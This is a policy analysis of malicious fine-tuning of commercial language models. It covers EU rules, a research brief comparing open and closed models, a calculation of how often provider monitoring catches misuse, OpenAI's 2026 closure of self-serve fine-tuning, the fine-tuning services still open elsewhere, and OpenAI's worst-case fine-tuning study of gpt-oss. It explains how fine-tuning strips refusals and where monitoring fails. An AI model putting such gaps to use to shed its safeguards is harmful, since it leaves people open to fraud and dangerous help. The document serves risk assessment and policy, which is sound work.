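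The 2026 amendments added a ban that applies more directly to malicious fine-tuning. From December 2, 2026, it covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, the ban applies to anyone who uses or markets a system for that purpose, and to anyone who markets a system without reasonable safety measures against such content. A company that let customers train those measures out of an image model might therefore break the ban without intending to produce the content.

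The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, not other EU law such as the rules on liability. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent chatbot would have to rely on those other rules. Using a fine-tuned model to commit fraud is still fraud, whether or not the AI Act treats the customer as a provider. The Act's fines and documentation duties are more likely to influence an established company than a fraudster using a false name.

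### Whether fine-tuning makes closed models as risky as open ones

In January 2024, the researchers who ran the ten-example experiment published a brief with Stanford HAI in response to proposals to restrict the release of open models, for example through export controls. One reason for such restrictions is that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Customers could also remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it, so the researchers concluded that closed models with fine-tuning access are "much closer" to open ones in risk.

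This also weakened OpenAI's argument to regulators that models such as GPT-3.5 are not high-risk if the provider excludes high-risk uses in its guidelines, periodically assesses misuse and takes reasonable precautions. If a customer can remove the model's refusals, those precautions have to include safeguards that still work afterward.

The researchers considered several remedies, including filtering customers' data and the model's replies, and repeating the safety training after each fine-tuning job. They judged none foolproof, but suggested that providers could use license agreements to make some a condition of access. They also wanted providers to warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, because a company that relied on them could face liability. Their example was a developer of an educational app for schoolchildren who doesn't realize the safeguards are gone.

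They also recommended legal protection for researchers who test models responsibly. An outside researcher who repeated the 2023 experiment without OpenAI's permission could lose access.

EU law is partly consistent with the brief. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free license are exempt from some duties unless the model poses systemic risk. In that case, the same risk duties apply whether or not the weights are public.

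The main objection to the brief's comparison is that a provider can monitor a hosted model and cut off a customer who misuses it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects a user who may be planning violence. The researchers partly conceded this objection, agreeing that closed models may become easier to protect in the future, though perhaps with less privacy if companies inspect all customer data.

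How much monitoring helps depends on how many harmful replies the customer needs. Suppose a provider flags each harmful exchange with probability $d$, independently of the others, and ends access at the first flag. The expected number of harmful replies before that flag is

$$\frac{1-d}{d}$$

which is 19 when $d$ is 5%. A fraudster who needs thousands of replies to victims would soon lose the model, even though the monitor misses 95% of harmful exchanges. But a customer who needs only one set of instructions would get it 95% of the time, and for that customer a hosted model is hardly safer than an open one. The fraudster could also return with a new account, unless the provider checks identities well enough to recognize them.

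## OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning in 2026 and the services that remain

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, where a customer could start a job without speaking to anyone at the company. Researchers ran many of the attacks described so far on this service. OpenAI once reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models there since August 2023.

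### The timetable and how it changed

OpenAI notified developers on May 7, 2026 and set January 6, 2027 as the cutoff for new jobs. It later moved the cutoff to December 15, 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's notice.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New jobs for organizations that have never fine-tuned a model |
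| July 2, 2026 | New jobs for organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models |
| December 15, 2026 | New jobs for everyone else |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with all their fine-tuned versions |

The July step based access to training on how active customers were. It could cut off an honest company that had paused its project for the spring while still letting a malicious customer who used a harmful model every week train another.

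A fine-tuned model keeps running until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI first wrote that it would disable these models when it "deprecated" the base model, which by its own definition meant announcing the retirement. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that this can't have been what OpenAI meant, because it had announced the October retirements in April and the fine-tuned models were still answering requests in October. By November, OpenAI had clarified that fine-tuned versions shut down on the same schedule as their base models.

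The October retirements included o4-mini, the only model that OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, so that method ended almost two months before the general cutoff. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed, besides o4-mini, only GPT-4.1 in three sizes for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, and GPT-4o for training with images. OpenAI will retire these remaining models by January 14, so a customer who trains a model on December 14 will be able to use it for only a month.

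OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January retirements. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and it doesn't explain the shorter notice in its schedule. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but doesn't say whether this includes fine-tuned versions.

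The retirements also shut down harmful models that OpenAI's checks missed. A malicious customer who trained one in 2025 will lose access to it but keep anything already obtained from it.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, saying that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses require fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). None of the passages quoted by Sawers or by customers mentions misuse or safety. The published attacks may have influenced the decision, but there is no evidence that they did.

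The claim about cost is plausible for small jobs. Instead of training on 50 examples of 500 tokens each, a customer can put all 25,000 tokens into every request. At the price of GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model released in September 2026, the examples add a quarter of a cent per request, or $25 for 10,000 requests. If OpenAI can reuse them from its cache, that falls to about $2.50.

Prompting is a poorer substitute for fine-tuning when the job is large. The models that OpenAI recommends as replacements accept about 1.05 million tokens at a time, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). That is enough for about 2,100 examples of this size, so the 6,000 that OpenAI's researchers used in many of their 2025 experiments would not fit. OpenAI's guide still lists training on more examples than fit in a prompt as an advantage of fine-tuning, along with shorter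 prompts, cheaper small models, and not having to send sensitive data with every request.

Customers suggested other motives. One wrote in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* that OpenAI might be saving money, and another guessed in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that OpenAI was short of computing capacity. Both guesses are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since a company is more likely to drop a little-used service if it is also expensive to run.

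Whatever OpenAI's motive, prompting is safer for the provider than fine-tuning because a classifier can check the customer's instructions in each request and the weights keep their safety training.

### The newest models were never open

OpenAI appears never to have opened any model from GPT-5 onward to self-serve fine-tuning. Its August 2026 list contains none, and Sawers reports that OpenAI confirmed it would add no models during the closure. OpenAI's *Changelog* for late May to early November 2026 announces GPT-5.6 and several GPT-6 models but does not mention fine-tuning for any of them.

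The closure therefore cuts malicious customers off from models that were already well behind OpenAI's best. This matters more for someone who wants a deceptive chatbot, which GPT-4 could already be in 2023, than for someone who wants help with an advanced cyberattack, which the older models may be unable to give. It also matters for someone who wants the books or email addresses that GPT-4o memorized, because they can't get them by fine-tuning another company's model.

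For some sensitive uses, OpenAI now trains the specialized model itself and chooses who may use it. Through its Daybreak program, approved security teams can apply for models trained to reproduce vulnerabilities and test exploits on systems they have permission to attack. A security firm that might once have uploaded exploits as training data can apply for one of these models instead. GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biology, is available only to organizations approved for internal research.

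This arrangement prevents attackers from using a training file and makes the approval more important. OpenAI no longer has to guess a customer's purpose from a file, but the approved customer receives a model more capable of dangerous work than a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would have been, so a stolen account or a false application would do more damage. Firms with unusual needs can also no longer train the model on their own records.

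### Where customers can still train

Microsoft expanded its fine-tuning service while OpenAI prepared to close its own. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) said that current customers could continue to train both models, and that Microsoft Foundry would be the only platform to offer this. In April, Microsoft (2026) let customers train o4-mini from more than 13 regions at lower prices and added the GPT-4.1 models as graders. In May, it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a private preview to "gated" general availability, which apparently means that it is a regular product but customers still need permission to use it.

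Google's and Amazon's fine-tuning services also remained open in May, according to Sawers. The table combines these announcements with the companies' documentation on admission and methods. Some of the information dates from the spring, so a customer starting in December should check whether a particular model is still available.

| Service | Models | Who may train | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Customers already using them | Supervised fine-tuning |
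| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini | Azure subscribers with the required role | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Customers whom Microsoft admits | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
| Google Cloud | Gemini models | Google Cloud customers, with no application among the steps | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku, the Claude model opened in 2024 | AWS customers who submit a form about their use | Supervised fine-tuning |
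| Amazon | Nova models | AWS customers | Includes reinforcement fine-tuning with the customer's own reward function |

The GPT-4.1 family's future at Microsoft is less certain. In June 2026, Microsoft listed October 14 as the retirement date for all three base models. It keeps some fine-tuned models running after their base models retire, so existing fine-tuned versions may outlast that date even if customers can't train new ones. Microsoft also offers other companies' models, and in *Announcing new fine tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry* it opened supervised fine-tuning of Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta.

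GPT-5, from August 2025, is probably the most capable OpenAI model that outside customers can still fine-tune. OpenAI will retire it from its API on December 11, 2026. Microsoft has so become the main provider deciding who may fine-tune an OpenAI model, and it screens jobs for only four categories of harm.

Some newer services give customers more control over training. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by former OpenAI staff, launched Tinker in October 2025. Customers write their own training program, including the loss function, and the company's machines run it on open-weight models. Customers can then download the trained model. The protective training methods that researchers have proposed for hosted services work only if the provider controls the loss or the updates, so a Tinker customer could leave them out. The provider can still refuse a customer or inspect the data, but it cannot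 monitor the model after the download.

Amazon's Nova Forge, announced in December 2025, lets customers start from earlier checkpoints of the Nova models and mix their own data with Amazon's. If a checkpoint predates safety training, it has few refusals for a customer to remove. The provider's choice of which customers to admit then matters more than its screening of their training files.

### How much danger malicious training added to gpt-oss

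A customer who leaves OpenAI's service can fine-tune a model with public weights, including OpenAI's own gpt-oss family. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning on biology and cybersecurity tasks. The biology tasks related to creating biological threats, and the model could browse the web while doing them. For cybersecurity, the model wrote and ran code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers aimed to increase the model's ability, which is harder than removing its refusals.

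The maliciously trained gpt-oss still performed worse than o3, a closed-weight reasoning model that OpenAI sold at the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both fields, the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what an attacker could do in biology, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss's weights.

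These comparisons are useful for deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker who can already download a similar one gains little from another. They are less useful for measuring how much the training itself added, since a model can fall short of o3 whether it improved a lot or hardly at all. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and the finding supported a release it wanted to make. But its researchers had more skill and computing power than nearly any malicious customer, so their failure to match o3 is good evidence that an ordinary criminal could not have done so in 2025, though better training methods could change that.

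The study covers biology and cyberattacks, two fields in which an attacker needs expert ability. It suggests that the base model's ability largely limits what a malicious customer can achieve in these fields. If so, a provider takes a much greater risk by offering fine-tuning on a model that is already dangerous when it doesn't refuse than on one like gpt-oss. The study gives little reassurance about fraud, harassment or slanted political chatbots, which only require a model that writes well and complies. Open-weight models have also improved since August 2025, so both comparisons would have to be repeated with newer models to show what an attacker gains today.

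### What the move to open weights changes

Sawers notes that low-rank adaptation remains available to any team that works with open models. A malicious customer who trains an open model on their own machines avoids moderation classifiers and post-training evaluations, and has no account for a provider to close. Providers would also have no training file to give to the police after a crime.

How much the closure adds to the danger depends on what customers would otherwise have done. Someone whose job OpenAI rejected could already have turned to an open model, so the closure gives a determined attacker no new option. The closure matters more for careless or less skilled people. Some will give up when the easy service disappears, while others will learn to use tools that leave no records. Nobody has published figures on how many give up or switch.

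Most honest customers may not move to open models. In Sawers's article, Laurie Voss of Arize argues that a few firms with specialist teams and their own computing clusters are training more than ever, while everyone else now improves the prompts, tools and tests around an unmodified model. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, so it stands to benefit from that shift.

Honest customers who move lose OpenAI's post-training evaluation, which sometimes detected safety problems caused by their own data. A clinic that trains an open model on its own records has to build comparable tests, or it may not notice that the model now answers requests it used to refuse. If the clinic rents training from a company that hosts open models, it may get some screening, depending on the company.

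Researchers also lose a way to test commercial models independently. They can repeat many experiments on open models, but the results don't always carry over. Training on insecure code had a much weaker effect on the Qwen programming model than on GPT-4o. Researchers also can't use open models to study a provider's screening, which outsiders could examine only by submitting jobs as customers. The remaining services still allow that, subject to their terms, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o models from the 2025 studies stop running by January 14, after which outside researchers can't test them again.
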